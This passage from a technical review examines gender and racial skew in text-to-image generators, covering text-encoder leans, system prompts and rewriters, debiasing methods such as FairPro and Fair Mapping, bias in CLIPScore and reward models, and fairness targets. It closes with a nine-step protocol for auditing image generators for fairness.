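A better test of the source of the skew would combine steps that these studies took separately. Researchers would move the neutral embedding to the midpoint between the original male and female versions, without looking at the images, and then count the men and women who appear. They would compare the result with that of an equally large shift in a direction unrelated to gender, to account for the distortion effect suggested by the Fair Mapping results. They would also repeat the test at several strengths in both directions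 to estimate how strongly the network responds. The skew at the midpoint would then be a reasonable estimate of the denoising network's contribution.

### Skew that remains, and what the edits cost

Even the strongest method in the table leaves an average majority of 63%, and less familiar wording makes the results worse. When *LightFair* used 30 occupation captions from a LAION dataset instead of its standard template, Bias-O in Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell only from 0.61 to 0.48. Adding a gender vector in FLUX.1 barely changed the racial mix, and Sambandham and Schön had to use vectors for combinations such as "black female" to change both gender and race. In Fu and colleagues' tests, correcting gender and race together gave a race score of 0.32, compared with 0.39 when they corrected race alone.

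Some edits also damage the images or weaken their link to the prompt. People rated the match between images and occupation prompts at 3.68 for the original Stable Diffusion and 3.08 after Fair Mapping's gender correction, although they rated the corrected images as more realistic. In *LightFair*'s tests, debiasVL cut an automated aesthetic score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 5.12 to 3.53. A loss that large makes it hard to attribute the accompanying fall in skew to the removal of gender alone. Sambandham and Schön found that images stopped resembling the requested occupation when $\alpha$ went above about 3. They measured this with models that answer questions about pictures, because scoring the match with CLIP would use the same encoder they had edited.

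Other methods had smaller drawbacks. FairImagen's image quality score fell from 0.574 to 0.541, and its score for agreement with the prompt fell from 0.785 to 0.771. *LightFair* reports that most of its quality measures improved. Participants in its user study also rated the images higher than the originals, but they agreed with one another only slightly.

Neutralizing an embedding can also produce people who look more gender-neutral, instead of an even mix of men and women. Fu and colleagues describe a firefighter who has a beard when the gender noise is left in the embedding and a smooth, less distinctly male face when it is removed. This doesn't always happen. *LightFair* reports 5 ambiguous faces among 100 doctors after its edit, compared with 6 before.

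A less visible drawback of Fair Mapping is that it can discard details of the user's prompt. Before using the new layers, Fair Mapping runs a detector that finds the training prompt most similar to the user's. If the two are close enough and the training prompt names no group, it replaces the user's prompt. A request for "a tired doctor on a night shift" could therefore become "an image of a doctor". If the training prompt does name a group, the text is supposed to skip the new layers, so that a request for a male doctor still produces one.

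Groups of people are difficult for any method that edits one vector for the whole prompt. Sambandham and Schön warn that adding a "female" vector to the prompt "a team of doctors" could make everyone on the team a woman. Men and women might then appear equally often across many images, but each team would be all men or all women.

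## Image systems in which a language model reads the prompt

CLIP always turns "an image of a doctor" into the same vectors, so a researcher can measure or edit that embedding knowing it depends only on the words. In many newer image generators, a large language model reads the prompt along with a system prompt, a hidden instruction from the developers. The same words can then have different embeddings, depending on the system prompt.

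### T5 beside CLIP

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 are an intermediate step, since they use T5 alongside CLIP but add no hidden instruction. According to *oboro*, T5 better captures spatial relationships and text that should appear in the picture.

T5 may also store concepts differently from CLIP. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026), a paper about blocking unsafe images, found that CLIP's embeddings of prompts about nudity form a tight cluster, while T5's are much more spread out. Methods for removing unwanted concepts from embeddings also worked poorly in generators that use T5. The proposed explanation is that T5 spreads part of a word's meaning into the vectors of neighboring words. If it does the same with gender, a researcher who compares T5's vectors only at the word "doctor" could miss part of the lean.

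Comparing releases reveals little about T5's effect. In Gupta and Brown's audit of four generators, only Stable Diffusion 3 Medium used T5. It drew white people in 62.0% of its images, compared with 56.7% to 60.7% for the others, but its denoising network and training were also new.

### The instruction becomes part of the embedding

Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, studied four LLM-based systems and published their hidden instructions, summarized here:

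| System | Language model | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| SANA 1.5 | Gemma 2 | Write an "enhanced prompt" with details such as colors, textures and spatial relationships |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | Describe the color, shape, size, texture, quantity, text and layout of objects and background |
| FLUX.2 | Mistral Small | Give structured responses about objects, their attributes and actions, without speculation |
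| OmniGen2 | Qwen2.5-VL | Generate high-quality images that follow the user's instructions |

None of the instructions specifies a gender or race for people. SANA's instruction includes a worked example with "a diverse crowd of people".

The language model can pass its internal vectors to the denoising network without writing a new prompt. Even then, as in CLIP, each position can draw on everything before it, so the vector at "botanist" can include information from the instruction. When the instruction asks for a more detailed description, the vectors may already reflect details the model would add, including a gender.

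Park and colleagues write the embedding as

$$e = f(u; s)$$

where $u$ is the user's prompt and $s$ the system prompt. A lean therefore belongs to a language model and an instruction together. Qwen-Image and OmniGen2 both use Qwen2.5-VL, but their instructions differ, so a lean measured in one needn't hold in the other. Within one system, a valid comparison of neutral and attribute prompts has to use the same instruction for both.

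### CompBias

To compare LLM-based systems with older designs, Park and colleagues built CompBias, a set of 1,024 prompts. It covers 256 occupations at four levels of detail:

- **Neutral:** "a botanist".
- **Attribute:** "an Asian botanist".
- **Attribute and context:** "an Asian botanist is listening to music".
- **Expanded:** a long description that another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote from the occupation alone.

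The researchers ran the prompts through the four LLM-based systems and four generators that use CLIP and T5. Each made ten images per prompt, or 10,240 in all. A vision-language model, Llama 3.2, labelled the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people shown, and the score left out any attribute that the prompt specified.

The score is the distance of the group shares from equal shares, scaled so that 0 means equal shares and 1 means that only one group appears. A third gender category in the labels and the small number of images both make the scores look high. If the distance is the usual Euclidean one, an even split between men and women scores 0.5 when nobody is in the third category. Even a perfectly balanced generator would average about 0.3 by chance if each prompt is scored separately.

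The LLM-based systems had higher average scores at all four levels, and Qwen-Image had the highest score overall. Park and colleagues then repeated the labelling for six of the generators with a different model, InternVL3:

| Generator | Neutral | Attribute | Attribute and context | Expanded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.773 | 0.821 | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.823 |
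| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.756 | 0.801 | 0.827 | 0.841 | 0.806 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.805 | 0.826 | 0.818 | 0.851 | 0.825 |
| FLUX.1-Kontext | 0.837 | 0.830 | 0.841 | 0.859 | 0.842 |
| SANA 1.5 (LLM-based) | 0.845 | 0.865 | 0.859 | 0.878 | 0.862 |
| Qwen-Image (LLM-based) | 0.848 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.881 | 0.867 |

Both LLM-based systems score higher than the four older designs at every level, but the difference is small. The group averages are about 0.04 apart, roughly the spread among the older designs. The gap narrows from about 0.05 for neutral prompts to about 0.03 for expanded ones.

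The ranking also depends partly on the labels. When GPT-4o labelled the images, FLUX.1-Kontext scored 0.886, higher than SANA's 0.859. With a different set of age categories, SANA scored slightly lower than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. Qwen-Image ranked first in every version, so the evidence that it is unusually skewed is stronger than the evidence about LLM-based systems in general.

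Even a large, consistent gap wouldn't show that the language model caused it. The two groups also differ in their denoising networks, training pictures and later tuning, and any of these could reduce the variety of people in the images. Wang and colleagues' generators, which differ only in how they encode the text, would allow a fairer comparison.

#### Why more detail raised the scores

Scores generally rose as the prompts became more detailed, partly because naming one attribute can skew another. In Park and colleagues' images, "a female civil engineer" was often a white woman with blonde hair. *BiasIG* (2026) reports a similar effect in a version of SDXL, where adding "South Asian" to "tennis player" produced mostly men, while the other racial terms left the gender split balanced.

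Many of the expanded prompts aren't neutral. Qwen2.5 turned "a home health aide" into a description of "a professional woman in her late 40s" and gave a cab driver "his weathered face". Unless the scoring left gender out for these prompts, a generator that followed the text perfectly would draw ten women for the health aide and get the maximum gender score. The scores at this level therefore partly measure the stereotypes of Qwen2.5, which wrote the expanded prompts for all eight generators.

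### Removing the instruction

Park and colleagues suspected that the system prompts added bias, so they compared embeddings of the neutral prompts with and without them. They averaged the embeddings of words such as "man" and "he", did the same for words such as "woman" and "she", and measured each average's cosine similarity to the occupation. With the system prompt, the similarities were 0.712 for the male words and 0.682 for the female ones. Without it, they were 0.705 and 0.692. Removing the system prompt therefore reduced the male lean from 0.030 to 0.013 but did not eliminate it.

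They also had the language model generate text from its representation of each neutral prompt. The text often contained gendered words, but did so much less often after they removed the system prompt. In 64% of cases, the demographic attributes in the text matched those in the images.

That figure should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If 76% of the texts and 76% of the images showed men, with no connection between the two, they would still agree about 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). The published figure covers attributes besides gender, so the right baseline could be quite different. Pairing each text with the images for a randomly chosen occupation would give an estimate. The text is also only a probe, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, because some of these generators never receive it.

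The most informative test is to remove the instruction and see whether the images change. The next table gives the scores at all four levels, using Llama 3.2's labels. The last column shows FairPro, Park and colleagues' correction method.

| System | Attribute | Default instruction | No instruction | FairPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Gender | 0.925 | 0.917 | 0.816 |
| Qwen-Image | Ethnicity | 0.826 | 0.809 | 0.741 |
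| SANA 1.5 | Gender | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.771 |
| SANA 1.5 | Ethnicity | 0.828 | 0.799 | 0.709 |

Removing the instruction barely changed the gender scores, and SANA's went up slightly. With InternVL3's labels, the scores fell by 0.008 for SANA and 0.019 for Qwen-Image. On TIBET, another set of prompts, the gender scores fell by about 0.03. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 agreed on only 82% of the labels, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 don't mean much.

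These results don't fit well with the claim that system prompts strongly shape the skew. The gap in the embeddings more than halved, but nearly all the gender skew in the images remained. A denoising network trained with the instruction may respond unpredictably without it, which could complicate the comparison. Still, the simplest explanation is that most of the skew comes from something else, such as the language model's own associations or the denoising network.

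### FairPro

FairPro replaces the fixed instruction with a new one for each prompt. It first prompts the generator's own language model to identify problems the original instruction could cause for that prompt, such as stereotypes, a lack of diversity or cultural assumptions. The language model then writes a new instruction that addresses those problems, and the generator uses this instruction to encode the user's unchanged prompt. If the user asks for "a female data engineer", the new instruction should keep her gender and encourage variety in everything else.

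FairPro reduced the scores much more than removing the instruction did, but most of the skew remained. If nobody was labelled with the third gender category, the gender scores mean the majority's share fell from about 94% to 84% in SANA and from about 95% to 87% in Qwen-Image.

The wording of a fairness instruction evidently matters. When the language model wrote the instruction without seeing the user's prompt or being told to look for biases, the average score on neutral prompts rose from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA. Park and colleagues mention the increase only for SANA. FairPro lowered the original scores to 0.804 in Qwen-Image and 0.746 in SANA.

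They also tried rewriting the user's prompt while keeping the original instruction, which changed the scores by less than 0.01. One rewrite turned "A doctor" into "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", where "diverse" describes the settings rather than the people.

FairPro added about 5% to Qwen-Image's running time and 23% to SANA's. Scores on a general test of prompt-following hardly changed, though the match between SANA's images and the neutral prompts fell from 0.275 to 0.262. FairPro's success, like that of the embedding edits, doesn't show that the original instruction caused the skew.

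### Amplification after the text

Another benchmark also found more skew in generators built around language models, but its explanation is different. In *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested seven unified models, which can both answer questions about pictures and generate them. Each model made 160 images for each of 52 occupations from prompts such as "a photo of a teacher". The models' gender scores, where higher means more skewed, ranged from 0.748 to 0.978, compared with 0.737 for FLUX.1-dev and 0.590 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

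Zhao and colleagues then examined the components of two of the models. In BLIP3-o, the most skewed, they found little bias in the part that understands text and pictures, with scores under 0.06. The language model produced nearly identical internal representations each time, and the layer connecting it to the image decoder amplified the bias. In Harmon, the decoder amplified the bias most, within the first ten steps of generation.

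This is a plausible alternative to the instruction as the source of the skew, and it would explain why removing the instruction from Qwen-Image and SANA had so little effect. But a score under 0.06 doesn't rule out the text as another source. If the connecting layer in BLIP3-o amplifies a small lean already in the text, both contribute to the skew.

### Rewriting the prompt

Some image systems go further and have a language model write a new prompt before the encoder sees it. FLUX.2, for example, offers this as an option. If $u$ is the user's prompt and $r$ a possible rewrite, the share of women in the images is

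$$P(\text{woman}\mid u) = \sum_r P(r\mid u)\,P(\text{woman}\mid r)$$

If the rewriter turns "a doctor" into "a male doctor" 70% of the time and "a female doctor" 30% of the time, a generator that follows the text will draw women 30% of the time. That skew comes entirely from the rewriter, regardless of how the embedding of "a doctor" leans.

The same mechanism can reduce skew. In *FairT2I* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025), a language model lists the attributes that a prompt might leave to stereotype. The program then picks a value at random and adds it to the prompt, as in "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary". The odds can be equal or follow employment statistics, with a temperature setting $T$ that moves them toward equality. If 10% of firefighters are women, $T=1$ gives 10% women, $T=2$ gives 25%, and very high values give close to 50%. *BiasIG* found that one prompt-based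 method improved Stable Diffusion 1.5's score for implicit bias by 7.8%, more than a method that retrained part of the generator. But a word added to diversify race can skew gender, as the tennis player example shows.

A language model's answers to direct questions don't reliably predict what it will write. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that models' direct answers about gender followed national patterns, while the stories they wrote in local languages had too many male characters. Other researchers have found too many women in stories written without country-specific context, so the direction of a rewriter's bias may depend on the task.

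In a closed product, an outsider usually sees only the typed prompt and the finished picture. The company controls the hidden instruction, the rewriter and the encoder, and can change them without notice. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues point out in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (2024) that such systems may also silently translate prompts. Running the typed sentence through a public copy of CLIP therefore doesn't help, because the product may never have encoded that sentence. If the company published the rewritten prompt, outsiders could see whether it named a gender, but they would still need the encoder and its instruction to measure a lean.

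### Languages with grammatical gender

In some languages, a neutral prompt about an occupation is hard to write. German has "Doktor" for a male doctor and "Doktorin" for a female one, and by convention the masculine form also covers a doctor of unspecified gender. An encoder given "Doktor" has to infer which meaning the user intended.

Friedrich and colleagues tested five multilingual image generators, whose text encoders included versions of CLIP, T5 and Gemma 2, in nine languages. They made more than 1.8 million images from prompts about 150 occupations and 20 adjectives. All five showed strong gender skew. The skew varied between languages, without a clear link to grammatical gender. Describing the job instead of naming it, as in "a person who manages finances for others as a profession", usually reduced the skew but didn't remove it.

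Low skew wasn't always a good sign. In languages a generator hadn't learned, the gender split was often close to even because the pictures had little to do with the prompt.

Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Content*, found that grammatical gender had a large effect on the gender of people in images from DALL-E 3, Ideogram 3 and Flux 1.1 Pro. They chose nouns whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype, such as the feminine French word "sentinelle" (guard). With masculine nouns, 73% of the people were men, compared with 22% for the English translations. With feminine nouns, 38% were women, compared with 28% in English. The effect sometimes reversed. In DALL-E 3's images, 53% of the people were women for the English translations of the feminine German nouns, but only 25% were for the German nouns themselves.

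The two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem. Friedrich and colleagues' score, like BiasScore, ignores direction, so it would be the same if an English job title produced 90% women and its masculine translation produced 90% men. Saeed and colleagues measured direction, but they chose unusual words. Their masculine nouns include "Wildfang", which translates to "tomboy", and that isn't a neutral comparison because "tomboy" already refers to a girl.

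*BAFIS* found that German prompts reduced gender skew in most job categories, but those prompts include feminine job titles such as "Buchhalterin" (female accountant). If the category totals include these titles, part of the improvement comes from prompts that specified women. When the researchers scored prompts individually and left out the feminine titles, they found no significant difference between the languages. For ordinary German job titles, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew more than 80% men.

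The effect on race was much larger. Switching from English to German raised the share of white faces from 68% to 97% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but only from 43% to 46% in DALL-E 3. Stable Diffusion may draw more white people because it treats German text as a sign that the person is German. In that case, the prompt's language is a demographic cue even when no word in the prompt names a group.

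## What this means for testing image generators for fairness

Bias in a text encoder can distort the tests as well as the images. Besides counting who appears, developers usually check that the pictures match their prompts, and many use CLIPScore for this. CLIPScore is based on the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the picture. If CLIP places "nurse" nearer to pictures of women, a picture of a male nurse will get a lower score than a picture of a female nurse that fits the prompt equally well.

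### Scores that favor stereotypes

In the photographs of doctors and nurses that Kuchlous and colleagues collected, CLIP's scores favored men by 0.020 for "doctor" and women by 0.061 for "nurse". The researchers conclude that a generator drawing only male doctors and female nurses would score over 5% higher than a balanced one, but their averages imply about half that:

| Generator draws | "doctor" | "nurse" | Average |
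|---|---|---|---|
| only male doctors and female nurses | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.817 |
| men and women equally for both | 0.790 | 0.803 | 0.796 |
| only female doctors and male nurses | 0.780 | 0.772 | 0.776 |

The stereotyped generator scores 2.5% higher than the balanced one and 5.2% higher than the reversed one, but all three should tie if they follow their prompts equally well. The ranking matters more than the percentages, which depend on how the score is scaled. The evidence covers only two occupations, and clothing could explain part of the gap if more of the men wore white coats and more of the women wore scrubs.

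*EMoE* (2025) notes that researchers still use CLIPScore widely despite its known biases. Kim and colleagues used a CLIP score to check their debiased pictures against a neutral template, "Photo portrait of a {profession}, a person". *DebFilter* (2026), a paper on another debiasing method, found that pictures that still showed men tended to score higher with the neutral prompt, while pictures the method had changed to show women scored higher with a prompt such as "A female sheriff". Scoring every picture against a neutral prompt such as "a sheriff" can therefore make successful debiasing look like a loss of accuracy.

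CLIPScore can also drop after debiasing for reasons other than this bias. In Li and colleagues' tests, Fair Mapping's gender correction lowered the occupation score from 0.232 to 0.202, but changed the majority gender's share by only about 8 percentage points. Even with a gap as large as the one for "nurse", that change would lower the score by about 0.005. The two studies may scale their scores differently, but doubling the effect would still leave most of the drop unexplained. The corrected images probably did match their prompts less well, since people also rated them as a worse match.

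#### Newer scorers

Many developers now use reward models, networks that score pictures and are often trained on people's choices between them. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited CLIP and several of these models using matched pictures that differed mainly in race and gender. For occupation prompts, the models tended to score male faces higher for jobs that mostly men hold in the United States, and female faces higher for jobs that mostly women hold. Scores also tilted toward men overall, with male faces scoring higher for a substantial number of mostly female jobs. The reverse did not happen for mostly male jobs.

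Bias in a scorer can also skew the output, because developers use scorers to pick the best of several pictures or to train generators. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this by starting with noise that produced a picture of a chosen group from a neutral prompt, then repeatedly adjusting the noise to raise the score. Raising the ImageReward score turned over 39% of the pictures of women into pictures of men, and raising the CLIP score turned over 26%. However, they labelled the results with a CLIP image encoder, so some of the change, especially in the CLIP test, may have been in how CLIP classified the pictures rather than in how the people looked.

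Some apparent biases may be artifacts. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) tested four scorers that seemed to favor darker skin in synthetic pictures. The effect vanished on 210 real faces, where changing the skin tone in either direction lowered the score, so the scorers were apparently responding to the editing. This result is a reason to be cautious about racial comparisons on synthetic pictures, but it wouldn't explain why the higher-scoring gender changes with the job. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) also found that several reward models score attractive faces higher, so a group that a generator draws as more attractive could score higher for that reason alone.

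Replacing CLIP with a general vision-language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, made pairs of pictures in which the more stereotypical one contains an error. For example, the prompt might ask for an uneducated person in a study with exactly one closed book on the desk. One picture shows a less stereotypical person with one book, and the other a more stereotypical person with the wrong number of books. In 300 pairs about people, human judges chose the correct picture 86% of the time, CLIPScore 28%, VQAScore 47% and GPT-5 51%. (VQAScore uses a model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the text.)

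Guessing would be right half the time, so CLIPScore's 28% suggests that the stereotype led it to score the wrong picture higher. The results for VQAScore and GPT-5 are indistinguishable from guessing. These pairs varied religion, nationality and sexual orientation rather than gender, and GPT-5 dates from 2025, so a current model might do better on an occupation test. Anyone who uses a current model as a judge should first check whether it does.

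### What a fair scorer would have to do

Kuchlous and colleagues define fairness for a scorer using multiaccuracy, a condition from the theory of fair prediction. In plain terms, the scorer must be right on average within each group, and not just overall. Let $I_g$ be the pictures of group $g$, $s(i)$ the score that picture $i$ gets for a prompt, and $s^*(i)$ the score it deserves. The scorer is multiaccurate if, for every group,

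$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{i \in I_g}\left[s^*(i) - s(i)\right]\right| \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest average error allowed.

Suppose pictures of male and female nurses should get the same average score. A multiaccurate scorer will give any generator a score within $\alpha$ of that average, whatever mix of men and women it produces, so two generators' scores can differ by at most $2\alpha$. CLIP's gap for "nurse" is 0.061, so its $\alpha$ for that prompt is at least about 0.03.

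Being right on average is a fairly weak requirement. A scorer could rate every picture of a male doctor correctly but give every picture of a female doctor 0.5. If the women's pictures deserve scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average error is zero, yet every above-average picture of a woman gets too low a score. Kuchlous and colleagues also describe a stricter condition, multicalibration, which requires the scorer to be right on average at each level of true quality. Checking either condition requires a set of pictures that people have already rated, which researchers can reuse to test any scorer.

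#### Can the text alone reveal an unfair scorer?

Another of their theorems links multiaccuracy to the lean in the text. Suppose every picture of a group has an embedding within distance $r$ of that group's attribute prompt, and the groups deserve equal scores. If the scorer is multiaccurate, then

$$\left|\cos(f, f_m) - \cos(f, f_f)\right| \le 4\alpha + 2r$$

where $f$, $f_m$ and $f_f$ are the embeddings of the neutral, male and female prompts. A difference larger than the right-hand side proves that the scorer is not multiaccurate. Kuchlous and colleagues conclude that unequal distances in the text imply unfair scoring.

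That conclusion leaves out $r$, which is far too large in CLIP for the theorem to show unfairness. The biggest difference in the paper's table of occupations is 0.052, for "firefighter". The theorem could show unfairness there only if $r$ were below 0.026, which would require each picture to have a cosine similarity above 0.9996 with its attribute prompt. The photographs' average similarities to the words "doctor" and "nurse" were between 0.77 and 0.83, and adding a gender word is very unlikely to raise them enough. The evidence that CLIPScore is biased therefore comes from the direct comparison of photographs.

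#### Subclass-score

Their proposed remedy, subclass-score, compares each picture with every attribute prompt instead of the neutral one and keeps the highest score. Here is an invented example with two equally good pictures:

| Picture | "doctor" | "male doctor" | "female doctor" | Subclass-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| male doctor | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| female doctor | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

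The ordinary score is 0.02 higher for the man, while the subclass-score is the same for both. In Kuchlous and colleagues' test on doctors and nurses, the subclass-score stayed roughly constant as the share of men changed. They also tried averaging the pictures' embeddings before scoring, but this left about as much bias as the usual method.

Subclass-score doesn't guarantee fairness, since pictures of men could match "male doctor" better than pictures of women match "female doctor". The tester also has to list the groups, and pictures of someone who fits neither prompt well may score low. Because the score hardly changes with the gender mix, a generator that draws only men can score as well as a balanced one. This is appropriate for measuring how well pictures match a prompt, but someone still has to count the men and women in the pictures to check the gender mix.

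### What an embedding test is good for

Measuring the lean directly in the text encoder takes much less computing time than generating images. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFELM*, tested nine image generators with 246 prompts and 100 images per prompt, or 24,600 images for each generator. Generating that many images would take about 29 hours at the speed Li and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one older graphics processor. Encoding 246 neutral prompts, plus a male and a female version of each, takes seconds, because there are only 738 short texts. A developer can therefore screen thousands of prompts whenever an open model's encoder changes.

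The results can also help auditors choose which prompts to test. It makes sense to generate images for the prompts with the largest leans, but the audit should also include a random sample, because prompts with almost no lean can still produce skewed images. Testing only the prompts with large leans would miss these cases and couldn't estimate the skew of typical prompts.

A third use is locating a fault. If a new release draws fewer women but its encoder and prompts haven't changed, the developer can look for the cause in the denoising network, its training or the generation settings. If the encoder did change, a different lean could explain the drop but doesn't establish the cause, because the network may respond to the new embeddings differently.

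Measuring a text encoder's lean can't replace counting people in the generated images. The size of the lean doesn't determine how skewed the images will be, and it's uncertain what score counts as neutral. Outsiders also can't run the test on closed systems.

Embedding tests are least informative for debiasing methods that train on the same distances. With two groups, Fair Mapping's fairness loss is the spread of two distances, which is half the difference between them:

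$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left|d_m - d_f\right| = \left|\text{LBias}_m\right|$$

Li and colleagues trained their network to minimize the same quantity they later used to measure language bias. Their chart shows leans clustered around zero, which confirms that the training worked but isn't independent evidence of fairness. The training and test prompts also shared a template. The image counts are a better test, and they showed a much smaller improvement.

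### How many women should a generator draw?

Counting can show that 10% of the engineers in a set of images are women, but not whether 10% is too few. Smith and colleagues use "bias" to describe the skew and "fairness" to judge it against a norm, and they find that researchers often confuse the two. They distinguish "target fairness", which measures the distance from an ideal, from "threshold fairness", which adds a rule for how much deviation is acceptable. They argue that anyone who claims a generator is fair needs such a rule.

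An image generator can pass or fail a fairness test depending on the target it is compared with. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the share of women among Stable Diffusion's engineers was 40 percentage points below an equal split and 15 points below the share in the training pictures as a whole, but it matched the share in pictures whose captions didn't mention gender.

#### Equal shares

The simplest argument for equal shares is that the prompt "a doctor" gives no reason to draw a man rather than a woman. Equal shares also work as a target for prompts such as "a confident person", for which no workforce figures exist. Li and colleagues define a generator as "absolutely fair" if every group is equally likely for every keyword, though they call this definition "highly specific and constrained".

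For race, each group's equal share depends on which categories the tester uses. Li and colleagues used four (Black, Asian, White and Indian), so the target for Asian and Indian people together was 50%. Merging those two categories would cut that target to 33%. Smith and colleagues add that a generator can reach 50/50 and still serve one group worse, and that few researchers defend equal shares as a goal.

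#### Workforce shares

People may treat generated pictures as evidence about the world. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common different groups are. That is a reason for generated images to match real workforces, at least in a textbook or a news illustration. The generators in a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi did badly by that standard, coming within five percentage points of US workforce figures for only 8 of 43 occupations.

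If the target is to match the actual workforce, a tester has to choose a country and a year, and a generator that meets the target will reproduce the effects of existing barriers to a job. The target can also require a large skew. Women are 82% of US social workers, so a generator that drew women in half of its pictures of social workers would be 32 points off.

#### Training-data shares

Comparing a generator's output with its training pictures shows what the generator added, which helps in finding a fault. But the training pictures are hard to defend as a standard of fairness, because nobody chose the mix of people in web pictures to be fair. The result also depends on which captions are chosen, and most companies don't publish their training data.

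#### Historical prompts and Gemini

For some prompts, none of these targets makes sense. Every US president in the 1800s was a white man, so a generator asked for one should not draw women half the time or follow current workforce figures.

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. Google then paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Kuchlous and colleagues describe the problem as imposing diversity on prompts where it was historically inaccurate or inappropriate. Gemini could still have scored high on a fairness test made up only of modern neutral prompts.

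Jin and colleagues responded to the episode by also testing whether generators follow attribute prompts such as "a female lawyer". This is a sensible addition, but it wouldn't have caught this failure, because "a German soldier in 1943" contains no demographic word. The historical setting implies the expected group, and a test needs separate prompts for such cases.

The best target therefore depends on what the picture is for. Equal shares seem a reasonable default for open-ended prompts about the present, and workforce shares suit requests for a typical or representative picture. For historical scenes, the target should match the historical record. Publishing the raw shares lets readers who prefer a different target judge the results against it.

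#### Setting a pass mark

Smith and colleagues name *INFELM*, by Jin and colleagues, as one of the clearest examples of threshold fairness. Jin and colleagues use equal shares as the target, although their formula also accepts workforce figures. They base the pass mark on the "four-fifths rule", under which the smaller group should be at least 80% as large as the larger one. None of the nine generators they tested passed on either gender or skin tone. DALL-E 3 came closest on gender, but its score of 0.360, equivalent to a 68% majority, was still above the limit of 0.2.

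The pass mark is looser than its name suggests. For two groups, it allows a 60/40 split, where the smaller group is 67% the size of the larger. With five skin-tone groups, a generator could show one group in 5% of images and still pass if the other four had equal shares. A separate limit for each group would prevent that.

### A protocol

Tests of the same generator can disagree. The survey by Wu and colleagues cites one study that found only slight gender bias in DALL-E 2 and another that found it more severely biased than several other models. The following steps would make results easier to compare and interpret.

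1. Choose the target and the pass mark before generating any images, and explain the choice.

2. Write neutral prompts, matching attribute prompts, and prompts whose setting implies a group. The neutral prompts measure skew, and the others test whether the generator draws what the user asked for.

3. Use many templates. Suppose the men's share varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. Five templates with 80 images each would give a 95% interval of at least ±10 points around an even split, while 20 templates with 20 images each would give about ±7 from the same 400 images.

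4. For open models, measure the lean in all the token and pooled vectors that the denoising network receives, with "a person" as the baseline.

5. Generate enough images for the claim. For a single wording, 100 images give an interval of about ±10 points near an even split, 400 give ±5 and 1,000 give ±3. Showing that a generator is fair takes more images than spotting a large skew. If the true split is even, a tester needs about 325 images for a 90% chance that the whole interval falls between 40% and 60%.

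6. Label the people without using CLIP, and have humans check a random sample. *BiasIG* used a small vision-language model that its developers had fine-tuned on labelled faces. Not every such model is independent, since BLIP-2, a common choice, uses an image encoder from the CLIP family. Report unclear images instead of silently replacing them. For *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026), three people labelled 100 images per prompt, and the researchers regenerated any image on which the labellers disagreed. That gives clean labels but can change the shares. If 60 of 100 images show men, 30 show women and 10 are unclear, men are 67% of the clear images but could be anywhere from 60% to 70% of the whole set.

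7. Check separately whether the images match their prompts. *CuRe* (2025) warns that CLIP scorers trained on the same data as a generator can overestimate its quality. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) instead has a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, give a yes-or-no answer on whether the subject, action and setting are right. Roy and colleagues found that a small version of Qwen3-VL chose the correct picture in only 38% of their pairs about people, so this judge also needs a human check for each group.

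8. Test debiasing methods on occupations and wordings that weren't part of their training. If the tester picks prompts because the original generator skewed them most, both versions need fresh images. Some of those extreme results will have been luck, and the skew would shrink on a second run even without debiasing.

9. Report the results by stage: the text after any rewriting, the lean in each text vector, and the group shares in the finished images. For open models, add the shares with the embedding moved to the midpoint between the original male and female versions, and again with weaker guidance. For closed systems, give the exact prompts, the model version and the date, and leave the cause open.
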